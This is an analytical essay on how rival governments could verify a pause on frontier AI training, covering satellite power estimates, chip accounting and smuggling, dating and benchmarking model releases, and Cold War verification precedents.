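Epoch AI estimates a site's power by counting and measuring its cooling units, calculating how much heat they can remove, and inferring how much power the computers use. Where another figure was available for comparison, the cooling model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of it. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. But it adjusted the model using some of the same comparison figures, so errors at unfamiliar sites could be larger, and manufacturers' specifications allow for errors of up to a factor of two.

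Misidentifying cooling equipment causes larger errors in power estimates than miscounting it. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside. Both cases are hard to interpret from satellite images, even though neither company was trying to mislead observers.

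Public coverage is also incomplete. Epoch AI's database had 96 sites in early December 2026, and Epoch estimates that they hold 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. *How to Catch a GPU* gives a much lower figure, 15% of chips, for an earlier version of the database. Intelligence agencies presumably know more, but a site's absence from the public database is not evidence that anyone has hidden it.

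### What 100 megawatts can compute

An H100 chip draws 700 watts, and the servers and network around it roughly double that. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 150 MW, or 1.5 kW each. At a slightly lower 1.4 kW, a 100 MW site holds

100,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 71,000 chips

If developers get 40% of the chips' peak speed, as in the earlier examples, the site delivers about 2.9 × 10^19 FLOP per second. The table shows how long the site would take to complete training runs of three sizes, and how long it would take if the power estimate is wrong by a factor of 1.4 in either direction.

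| True power | H100s | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71 MW | 51,000 | 14 hours | 57 days | 284 days |
| 100 MW | 71,000 | 10 hours | 41 days | 203 days |
| 140 MW | 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 145 days |

For a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the error hardly matters, because the site could pass the limit in less than a day in every case. For the largest run, the time needed ranges from about five months to nine. These times assume 16-bit speeds. Epoch AI believes most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers, which could halve them.

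For estimating computing capacity, the type of chip matters more than the error in the power estimate. By Epoch AI's figures, Horinger in China gets 81,000 H100-equivalents from 170 MW of computing equipment, or about 48,000 per 100 MW. Colossus 2 in the United States gets 1.1 million from 946 MW, or about 118,000 per 100 MW. An analyst would therefore need to know which chips each site uses even if the power measurements were perfect.

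A site's official purpose is also weak evidence of how it will be used. TechNode (2026) reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips at a data center in Inner Mongolia. DeepSeek intends to use them for inference and has no current plans to train on them. Epoch AI's projection for a new building at Horinger implies that each chip is worth about half an H100, so DeepSeek would have roughly 80,000 H100-equivalents, a little more than the 100 MW site in the table. If DeepSeek started training on them during a pause, it could pass 10^24 FLOP within half a day without changing anything visible from orbit, provided that its network could link enough of the chips.

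Another reason new construction is weak evidence of cheating is that there is so much of it. Data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, and the International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that they would use about 1,000 in 2030 under governments' stated policies. That increase equals adding a 100 MW site, running at full power, every three days for five years. The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects* counts 62 computing centers in the Horinger New Area alone. A pause on frontier training would leave most of the demand for inference and ordinary cloud computing in place, so a complying state would keep building too. One more data hall is therefore about as likely to appear in a complying state as in a cheating one, which means its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

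### Four rules about construction

A freeze on all data-center construction would be the easiest rule to check, because new earthworks would usually be a breach a year or more before any chip ran. It would also do the most harm, because it would stop the halls that banks, hospitals and websites need. It would not cover an owner who put faster chips into an existing hall. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has been doubling every seven months and the record for power every ten, so some of the growth comes from better chips. The two governments would argue about whether converting a factory counts as construction, and about every site that was half-built when the freeze began.

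A cap on each side's total capacity would let governments choose what to build and replace old halls with new ones, but the parties would have to agree on a unit. Power is the easiest to measure by satellite, but a cap in megawatts favors the side with more efficient chips. With 10 GW each, the United States would have almost 12 million H100-equivalents at sites like Colossus 2, while China would have fewer than 5 million at sites like Horinger. China would therefore prefer to count H100-equivalents, which satellites can't observe. The parties could also disagree about how to count megawatts. At one Texas site, the operator reports 1.4 GW for the computing equipment, while Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* estimates about 2 GW once cooling and other uses are included. With discrepancies this large and so many sites missing from the public map, a state could exceed its cap by 10% and nobody could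 prove it from images.

The parties could instead allow both sides to keep building if they declare every site and admit inspectors. This is the only one of the four rules that could detect a forbidden run at a declared inference site. The parties would give up much less construction but expose more secrets, and they would dispute which rooms inspectors may enter and what they may record. The checks would take years to prepare, and meanwhile each side would add chips, leaving the other less time to respond.

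Satellites would still be useful for checking a site against its declaration. In 2025 a flight over the first Colossus site showed 35 gas turbines, although xAI's permits covered only 15. xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and an image from October showed 12. The dispute was easy to settle because the permits set an agreed limit and anyone could count the turbines.

The lightest rule would treat only an undeclared large site as a breach. It would place almost no burden on builders, but it would let a state train whatever it liked at its declared sites. Disputes would probably be about whether a site is an AI data center or something else, such as a bitcoin mine, and about who should have declared it. Outsiders often don't know who is using a site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a 221 MW campus in Inner Mongolia whose chips ByteDance "possibly" owns and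 uses.

Inspecting declared sites and banning undeclared ones work best together, because each covers the other's main gap. A state that trains at a declared site has to get past the inspectors, and if it builds an undeclared site to avoid them, finding that site is enough to establish a breach. If the parties also want to keep breakout times long, they could cap the number of chips, which inspectors could check on site.

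### Small and scattered sites

A cheater could try to evade detection by avoiding large sites. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a test in which satellite-image classification software found every data center above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 10,000 H100s needs cooling towers, which look out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hotel or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter container. *Verification for International AI Governance* assumes that developers will be able to spread training over many sites with little loss of efficiency, so that small sites will need monitoring too.

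A state could hide a larger site by disguising it. Teague and colleagues concluded that a determined state could put 100,000 H100s on the seabed, at great cost. The main obstacle is repairs. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and many common faults in such clusters need someone to replug or clean a part by hand. Teague and colleagues think a cheater would do better to hide the chips underground or in what looks like an ordinary industrial building.

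Scattering the chips across small sites still risks discovery, at least for a big training run. To finish 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about 200 days, a cheater would need 71 sites with 1,000 H100s each. If each site had, say, an independent 2% chance of discovery, the rival would have a 76% chance of finding at least one. The cheater would also need to obtain 71,000 chips without leaving a gap in the sales records, and to staff every site with technicians, any of whom might talk. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that whistleblower programs and records of who holds each chip could work even if developers split their training among small clusters.

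This reply is much weaker if the limit is low. A single site with 1,000 H100s would need eight years for a run of 10^26 FLOP, but it could reach 10^24 in 29 days while drawing 1.4 MW. Satellite images can therefore help a good deal in enforcing a limit near 10^26, but enforcing a limit of 10^24 would depend mostly on knowing where the chips went.

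## Counting chip purchases and stockpiles

Suppose that four months into a pause, a Chinese cloud company orders servers with 100,000 H100-equivalents. The company may plan to run existing models for its customers, which the pause allows. Officials may have encouraged the order as a hedge, so that China would not be behind if the pause collapsed. Or the government may be planning a breakout, since that many chips could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. The purchase records would look the same in all three cases, and the buyer may not yet have decided how to use the chips.

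A chip shortage makes large orders even harder to interpret. In May, the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) found that chip production had come to limit AI computing and that new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. Buyers who expect a shortage have good reason to order early and to order more than they need. A large order is therefore weak evidence of cheating, as is a new data hall. Large orders can still do harm, because each side's spare chips shorten the time the other would have to respond to a breakout.

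### Orders, deliveries, installation and use

A trigger could apply when a buyer orders chips, receives them, installs them or uses them. Orders give the earliest warning, but a buyer can cancel them, and they add no computing power until the chips arrive. The pause is meant to restrict how chips are used, but checking their use requires access to the computers.

Counting only installed chips would leave a large loophole, because a state could legally fill a warehouse with chips and then install them all at once. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a US Senate committee on December 3, 2026, that data centers often keep computers containing Nvidia chips in boxes for weeks or months before setting them up (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

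Delivery is the best breach trigger of the four because it happens on a particular date at a particular address, and both the seller and the shipper have records of it. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues requires 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, even within one country. The agreement's technical body must approve the transfer, and inspectors may watch it. An unannounced delivery would then be a breach whatever the buyer intended. A very large order could instead trigger a duty to explain it, which would give the rival some warning without treating a commercial decision as a violation.

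### From the factory to the unexplained remainder

Chip accounting compares the number of chips that should exist with the number that inspectors can find. It starts with production records. *How to Catch a GPU* points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need. Inspectors could therefore count most of the world's output at a few factories.

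Sales records then link the chips to buyers, and the buyers declare where they keep them. Inspectors visit those places and compare serial numbers with the register. For each owner, they calculate:

remainder = chips at the last count + chips received − chips shipped out or destroyed − chips found

The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, shows how hard the remainder can be to interpret. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to reporting cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Nvidia cataloged about 86,000 at the company's sites. The other 50,000 amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents, because most were newer models. Huang testified that Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's checks: "we got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes." Nvidia's top lawyer then barred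 further sales to Megaspeed, but Huang said Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling. The US Justice Department is investigating.

A remainder should therefore start an inquiry rather than count as a breach. But the parties could reasonably make it a breach to refuse to open the boxes, because an honest owner can clear up the doubt in an afternoon. Under the MIRI draft, an owner also can't excuse a remainder by describing the chips as broken or surplus, because they still count as working until the technical body certifies their destruction.

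#### The nuclear version

Nuclear inspectors have used a similar subtraction for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls the result "material unaccounted for" and judges it against a "significant quantity", the approximate amount that might be enough to make a bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms. Plants often handle plutonium as a powder or a liquid, so the measurements never match exactly. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms a year and measures it to within 1%, the records could be off by 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, without any theft. In the 1990s, a fuel plant at Tokai in Japan had about 70 kilograms unaccounted for, much of it dust stuck in the equipment.

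Chips are easier to count because each is a separate object that can carry a serial number. But companies sold them for years before anyone planned to account for them all, so the starting total is uncertain. Their small size also makes shipments harder to check. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors outside a missile factory could check any vehicle large enough to carry a missile, but almost any van can carry AI chips.

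Negotiators would also need to set a significant quantity for chips, such as the 7,900 H100-equivalents that could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in a year. That is 0.04% of a world stock of 20 million, so an inventory would have to account for 99.96% of all chips to rule out a hidden stockpile of that size. A first inventory is unlikely to be that complete.

### Moving chips to places where inspectors can count them

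Scher and colleagues would make chips easier to count by gathering them in declared facilities. The technical body could require a state to use fewer facilities if inspectors couldn't cover them all. Data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could usually stay where they are and add monitoring equipment. Owners of clusters with fewer than 1,000 would generally have to move their chips to a shared site, but they would still own the chips and could use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments could offer compensation or cheap electricity to encourage early declarations, and could buy broken chips so that nobody repaired them.

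The draft's timetable is too optimistic for small clusters. It requires a complete register within 120 days, but under the schedule in its own appendix, states would register clusters of 100 H100-equivalents by about day 100 and clusters of 16 only in the second year. A state that made an honest effort could easily be in breach on day 121. Later deadlines for smaller clusters would avoid this with little loss of security, because a forbidden run takes so long on a small cluster.

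The count can probably exclude ordinary phones and computers. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites a Plan A estimate that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world. The largest successful decentralized run had reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used specialized AI chips. A government might conceivably use hundreds of millions of devices, but it couldn't do so secretly.

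### Smuggled chips

Chip accounting is least reliable where buyers have already evaded controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but smugglers have supplied them anyway. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) quotes Huang admitting that smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips. He told senators that Nvidia had complied with export controls, and that the chips were reaching China through "our customers' customers' customer".

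Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total computing power and 3% of the world's. Epoch AI used two methods. The first took cases from indictments and news reports, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It assumed that the authorities and journalists had found about a quarter of the total. The second multiplied the number of sellers in China by the amount each might sell. The two methods gave about 530,000 and 700,000. Their rough agreement is reassuring, but both depend heavily on guesses about undetected smuggling.

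These chips are missing mainly from American records. Selling them is legal inside China, so Chinese authorities could probably find many of the owners. But an owner who declared them might expose a supplier to prosecution in the United States, and Beijing might not want to document how many the country has. The parties could agree not to use declarations made before a deadline as evidence in export-control cases. That would reward past smuggling, and Congress would dislike it, but it would let inspectors monitor some of the missing chips.

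### Chips made in China

Domestic production creates a different problem, because the state under inspection holds the factory records. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* describes how Huawei kept up production of its Ascend AI chips in 2024 and 2025 by drawing on a "die bank" from TSMC. A die is a piece of silicon that becomes a usable chip once packaged, usually with memory. A count of finished chips would have missed this stockpile, which Huawei could later turn into computing power. The MIRI draft therefore starts monitoring at fabrication and also covers memory, testing, packaging and assembly. It would halt production at any factory that inspectors could not monitor in this way.

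SemiAnalysis expected the Chinese manufacturer SMIC to have enough capacity to take over as the foreign dies ran out. Making chips from silicon wafers brings back some of the uncertainty of plutonium accounting, since many dies are defective. A factory that makes a million dies a year and reports that 60% of them work when 65% do could divert 50,000 good chips without leaving a gap in its books. If each had half the performance of an H100, they could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in under four months. Inspectors would need to test the rejected dies or watch them being destroyed.

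A Chinese chip also adds less computing power than an American one. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and projected that the gap would reach seventeen times by 2027. Counting chips would therefore overstate the computing power China produces domestically.

### What the missing chips could do

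*How to Catch a GPU* divides verification into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from forbidden work, preventing new chips from escaping the system, and finding chips that are already hidden. It predicts that the last task will fail first as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. The other 4.5 million consisted of about 1.1 million attributed to China and 3.4 million with other owners, some of them known smaller companies. The paper concludes that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Tracing a chip to its owner doesn't necessarily reveal which building it is in.

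Plan A's estimate that the United States and China could find 98.5% of existing chips is more optimistic, but the two governments would have better evidence. They could demand customer records from Nvidia and TSMC, while Epoch AI had to rely on public sources. On a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, the remaining 1.5% would be 300,000:

300,000 × 10^15 × 40% = 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP per second

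10^26 ÷ (1.2 × 10^20) ≈ 830,000 seconds, or about ten days

The stock has grown since investigators compiled these figures. If it has doubled, 1.5% of it could finish in five days. The table applies the calculation to the other gaps and counts each chip in the last row as one H100-equivalent.

| Missing chips | H100-equivalents | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed's unexplained remainder | 111,000 | 26 days |
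| Plan A's untraced 1.5% | 300,000 | 10 days |
| Epoch AI's middle estimate of smuggling | 660,000 | 4 days |
| Unaccounted for in *How to Catch a GPU* | about 1,000,000 | 3 days |

These times assume that a single project controls all the missing chips and can link them together. That is unlikely for smuggled chips, which dozens of sellers have passed on to many buyers. The figures are better read as upper limits on what a hidden project could do than as estimates.

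Plan A estimates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, because the legal projects have far more chips. In one branch of the scenario, the hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and roughly half of them are doing AI research, which outnumbers the hidden project's chips by about 200 to 1. Plan A also calls for progress to come mainly from adding chips rather than inventing better methods, because a hidden project could steal a method far more easily than a hundred million chips.

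The estimate of a decade is less certain than the arithmetic. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the AI Futures Project describes its model of hidden projects as a current best guess and lists the subject for further research. The plan also requires companies to publish new algorithms, including those that the two governments then ban, and a hidden project could use them anyway.

### Whether stocks should grow during a pause

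Plan A depends on a growing stock of legal chips, and critics consider that growth dangerous. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, from a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares the chips to dry wood that a city piles up while it holds back a fire. The fire is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster. Under Plan A, total computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and a hundredfold again by 2040, while rules hold back the software. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in computing power would make an explosion about five times faster. If the agreement then broke down, the speed-up would be:

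2033: 100 = 10^2, so 5^2 = 25 times faster

2040: 10,000 = 10^4, so 5^4 = 625 times faster

An explosion that would have taken a year without the extra chips would take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040. The banned algorithms would add to the danger, because a defector could start using all of them at once. More companies and countries would also have enough chips to try, and each would have a reason to move early because another might go first.

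A commenter on the forum version of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected to the 14-hour figure. Some experiments take a fixed time, such as a week, however many chips are available, so making a year's progress in a day would require finding a way around almost every such delay immediately. This is a good reason to distrust the exact figure, but even a few weeks could be too short for a government to detect a breach, decide what it means and act.

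Defenders of growth can reply that the chips would do useful work where both sides could see them. In Alexander's account, permitted AI produces rapid economic growth and medical advances, which give both countries something to lose if the agreement fails. New chips go straight to audited sites. Forethought accepts that extra computing power could also make AI safer, because developers could use large models that reason in readable text instead of smaller ones whose reasoning people can't follow. But audits help only if someone can stop a defector within days, so Plan A also relies on each side being able to disable the other's chips.

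Forethought leans toward the opposite approach, in which governments stop building chip factories and data centers and let software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if that approach proved unsafe, but they would be very reluctant to destroy a huge stock once they had let it accumulate. The drawback is that better software leaks to hidden projects more easily than hardware does. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a version of Plan A that focused on limiting computing power would be easier to enforce.

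Whether a pause should let legal chip stocks grow depends partly on whether secret or open cheating is more worrying. If the legal stock grows a hundredfold, 300,000 hidden chips drop from 1.5% of the total to 0.015%, and a secret project falls further behind legal ones. But an open defector would have far more declared chips to seize. In a complete halt, no legal project pulls ahead, so letting stocks grow would mostly make a breakout faster. A strict pause should therefore cap them.

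The MIRI draft lets its executive council limit annual chip production to replacements and modest expansion. Such a cap would have to limit computing power rather than the number of chips, or companies could keep adding capacity by replacing old chips with faster ones. Even then, the existing stock would remain available for a breakout. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that dismantling the chips and their supply chain might put a breakout a decade or more away. They would keep both so that people could keep using existing AI, and they rely on strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules to make up for the shorter warning.

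## Judging model releases, demonstrations and announced plans

Chips and buildings show a rival's capacity, while a new model is evidence of work its developers have already done. Observers can rarely tell from the model when or how the developers did that work.

Suppose a pause on frontier training had begun on September 1, 2026. On October 23, the Beijing company Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 55 in tests by Artificial Analysis, an independent firm. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that no open-weight model had scored so well against the frontier before. Officials in Washington would have wondered how a Chinese company could release such a strong model seven weeks into the pause.

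Moonshot might have finished the model before September, distilled it (trained it on a stronger model's answers), post-trained a model it already had, or carried out a forbidden run. The launch post from Kimi, Moonshot's product site, describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, a model from July, with "substantially larger post-training compute". If that is true, a pause that covered only pre-training would have allowed the release. If the pause also capped post-training, someone would have to find out how much computation Moonshot used, and when.

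### Estimating and dating a training run

Analysts can estimate the computation behind a model from its size and training data, or from the chips and the time its developer used. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model, from December 2024, gives enough figures to do both. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training took 2.788 million hours on H800s, a version of the H100 made for China with the same peak speed. Assuming 40% of that speed, as before:

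6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

2.788 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 10^15 × 40% ≈ 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP

The estimates differ by about a fifth, and both are more than three times the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP. But both depend on DeepSeek's own figures. An outsider who has a model's weights can count its parameters but has to guess how many tokens it trained on. For a model that uses 60 billion parameters per token, a guess of 15 to 40 trillion tokens gives between 5.4 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. That range is narrow enough to enforce a limit of 10^24 but not one of 10^25. If the developer keeps the weights secret, outsiders have to guess the number of parameters too.

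A declared completion date is weak evidence unless the developer registers the model in advance. On the first day of a pause, each developer could submit a cryptographic hash of every model it has, including unfinished ones. A hash is a short fingerprint that reveals nothing about the model, but nobody can feasibly produce a different model that matches it. If the developer later releases a model and says it is an old one, inspectors can recompute the hash and check whether it matches one submitted that day.

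Post-training changes the parameters and therefore the fingerprint, so inspectors would also need to compare a new model with its registered parent. The parameters of a post-trained model usually stay close to the parent's, unlike those of a model trained from scratch. Moonshot has published the weights of both K3 and K3.1 Pro, so anyone could check its account this way. For a closed American model, inspectors would need the company's cooperation.

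A model's knowledge of recent events can prove that it was trained after they happened. For example, if a model can describe October's news without searching the web, someone trained it in October or later, though perhaps only briefly. But a model that can't describe that news may also have been trained that late, because the developer may have left out recent data.

Distillation is harder to establish from outside. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, but that evidence came from OpenAI's own customer account records. Distillation can also help companies with few chips keep up. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A strong model from a company with few known chips is therefore not, by itself,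 a sign that the company has hidden chips.

### Measuring distance from the trend

Another test is whether a model is better than the normal pace of progress would predict. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, and Epoch AI found that the record score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If that trend holds, a record-setting model released on November 12, 2026 should score about 168, with a 90% chance of falling between 164.5 and 174.1. That range spans eight months of progress, and one record-setting model in twenty would score above it by chance. Progress can also speed up for innocent reasons. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that evaluators found Anthropic's pace had doubled.

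During a pause, however, the old trend is the wrong baseline, because the record should rise much more slowly once developers stop pre-training. A model that only matched the old trend a year into the pause would be 14 points above the record at the pause's start, and the rival could reasonably ask for an explanation.

A smaller rise would prove much less. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024. Twenty-five days later, R1, which DeepSeek made by post-training V3, scored 139.7. That gain equals more than five months of progress at the frontier, and it took no new pre-training. A developer that is behind can also catch up by distilling the leaders' models, but it would find it much harder to go far beyond them that way. So a model that clearly beats every model from before the pause is better evidence of a forbidden run than one that only matches the best of them.

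The index is too imprecise to serve as a breach trigger. Kimi K3's score of 157.3 has a 90% range of 154.7 to 159.7. Globaia, a website that charts the index, notes that Epoch AI refits the whole scale as it adds models and benchmarks, which can shift old scores by a few points. If a treaty banned models that scored above 170, a refit could push a legal model over the limit without anyone changing the model. The parties could freeze one version of the index, but developers could then train for its tests, and the best models would eventually score close to the maximum.

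#### How far behind Chinese models are

The choice of tests makes an even larger difference to the measured gap between Chinese and American models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) reports that the model was about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026 according to tests by CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, but only about two months behind according to DeepSeek's own published results. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb calculated a gap of 2.2 months from the Artificial Analysis index, while Epoch AI's trend line implies about nine months.

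CAISI's figure is probably the more reliable guide to general ability. It chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and developers couldn't have trained for the ones that aren't public. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open-weight models 8–10 months behind on private tests and 4–6 months behind on public ones. Exaggeration isn't limited to China, though. SPAR Research found that developers' own scores were on average 5 percentage points higher than independent ones, with no significant difference between the two countries.

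The gap also changes with each release. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates that K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best publicly available closed models on December 3, 2026. Epoch AI puts the average gap for open-weight models since January 2026 at four months. It also finds that Chinese models of all kinds have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. A Chinese model three months behind the frontier would therefore be unusually good, but it would not be a reason to suspect cheating.

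First impressions of a model can be badly wrong about particular abilities. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, it claimed the model was comparable to the best American ones, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. A week later, American and British government testers published K3's results on a test of exploiting software flaws. K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

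### DeepSeek in January 2025

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Many investors had concluded that a Chinese company had matched the best American models for about $6 million, and that advanced chips mattered less than they had thought.

The $6 million figure was misleading. DeepSeek had estimated the cost of renting chips for V3's final training run at $5.6 million, which left out earlier experiments, salaries and the cost of building a computing cluster. In September 2025, it put the cost of post-training R1 at a further $294,000, again counting only chip rental.

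R1 was also close behind the American frontier. It was 130 days behind by Raschka's measure and about two months behind Epoch AI's trend. A later government evaluation described by NIST found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind the best American ones. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest around the time of R1's release, so that unusually good moment for China was a poor basis for expecting the gap to stay that small.

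V3's technical report did not support the idea that China had a secret stock of chips or that limits on computing were pointless, though an American government that trusted the first reports during a pause might have concluded either. The government should have worried instead that training V3 took only 2,048 chips and about 57 days. A site that size draws about 3 megawatts, too little to stand out in satellite images, yet it could do three times the computation allowed under a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

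### Claude Mythos Preview

Observers first overestimated R1, but some underestimated Claude Mythos Preview. When Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, it described a leap in the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws, and gave selected organizations access to help them secure their software. Skeptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on many tests.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model exploits flaws. By that measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some skeptics relied on results from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum, which hid the difference between them.

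It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Among 21 organizations, the number of serious vulnerabilities reported in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with as much money. When the maintainers of curl, which is heavily audited software, used Mythos Preview, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

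Even experts who accept the results disagree about whether they show a break in the trend. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's testers at AISI, called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. The blogger thezvi argued in *Claude Mythos #3* that a larger model and the passage of time explain the gain. If that is right, a jump above the trend would have been a useful warning under a pause, because a cap on computation is meant to stop developers from training larger models. But it would have been a poor breach trigger, because under a rule of "six months ahead of trend", the central estimate would have exceeded the threshold while the low end of the range would not.

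Epoch AI published its analysis more than two months after Anthropic's announcement. CNAS wants the US government to assess every major Chinese release within 72 hours, according to the translation in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). Three days is enough to decide whether to ask questions, but probably not to rule on a breach.

### Models that nobody has released

A rival that releases nothing may be complying, or it may be keeping its best models to itself. Developers routinely have models that they haven't released. Linford describes a research system that used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove a quantum computing conjecture from 2008. According to InternetUA's *Паніка через Kimi має припинитися* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argued in July 2026 that the American lead is even larger if one counts models still inside the laboratories. During a pause, a remark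 like that would worry Beijing.

A state that was cheating to gain a decisive advantage would have especially good reasons to keep its work secret. A year without a suspicious release, like a year without monitoring alarms, should therefore do little to reassure its rival.

Demonstrations can reveal some of what developers have not announced. Anyone with the expertise can check a mathematical proof, so a proof that no known model could have found is good evidence that a stronger model exists. But outsiders can learn little from it about how much computation the developer used, how many attempts failed or how much people helped. Developers also choose which demonstrations to publish. Kimi's launch post describes K3.1 Pro building a simulated human that could walk for 11.2 seconds. That is evidence that the model succeeded at least once, but not of how often it succeeds.

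### From ambitions to repudiation

Governments and companies also talk about what they intend to do, and these statements vary greatly in how much they commit anyone to.

| Kind of statement | Example | What it commits the speaker to |
|---|---|---|
| Ambition | In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive named artificial superintelligence as the company's goal | Nothing |
| Funded plan | In February 2025, Alibaba pledged 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) for cloud and AI infrastructure over three years | Spending, which the company can delay or redirect |
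| Procurement order | A cloud company orders servers with 100,000 H100-equivalents | A quantity and a delivery date, unless the buyer cancels |
| Formal repudiation | In August 1961, the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing | Open abandonment of the pause |

Real announcements often mix these. In January 2025, at the White House, OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centers over four years, $100 billion of it immediately. Elon Musk, who ran a rival AI company, said SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, denied. A Chinese analyst would have had to choose between two figures that differed by a factor of more than fifty. The construction site in Abilene, Texas, where work had started before the announcement, was better evidence than either figure.

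Chinese plans need to be read just as carefully. DeepSeek's reported plan to install 160,000 Huawei chips for inference is nearly as specific as an order, because it names the chip, quantity and region. The Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027. Most of that would also require inference rather than frontier training, so China could carry out the plan without breaking a pause. Even a plan that clearly conflicts with a pause may only show what a state would do if the pause ended.

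### The missile gap

The United States spent heavily because it overestimated the Soviet missile force in the late 1950s. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik that October. Khrushchev repeatedly boasted about mass-producing missiles, and in November 1959 he said a single factory had made 250 in a year. He wanted to deter the United States without paying for a large force.

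In 1958, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles in the early 1960s. Khrushchev's boasts contributed to the estimate, but so did a real missile test and the US Air Force's tendency to assume the worst, and U-2 spy planes had photographed too little of the country to show that the missiles weren't there. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960, and as president he sped up American missile programs. In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, fewer than the United States had.

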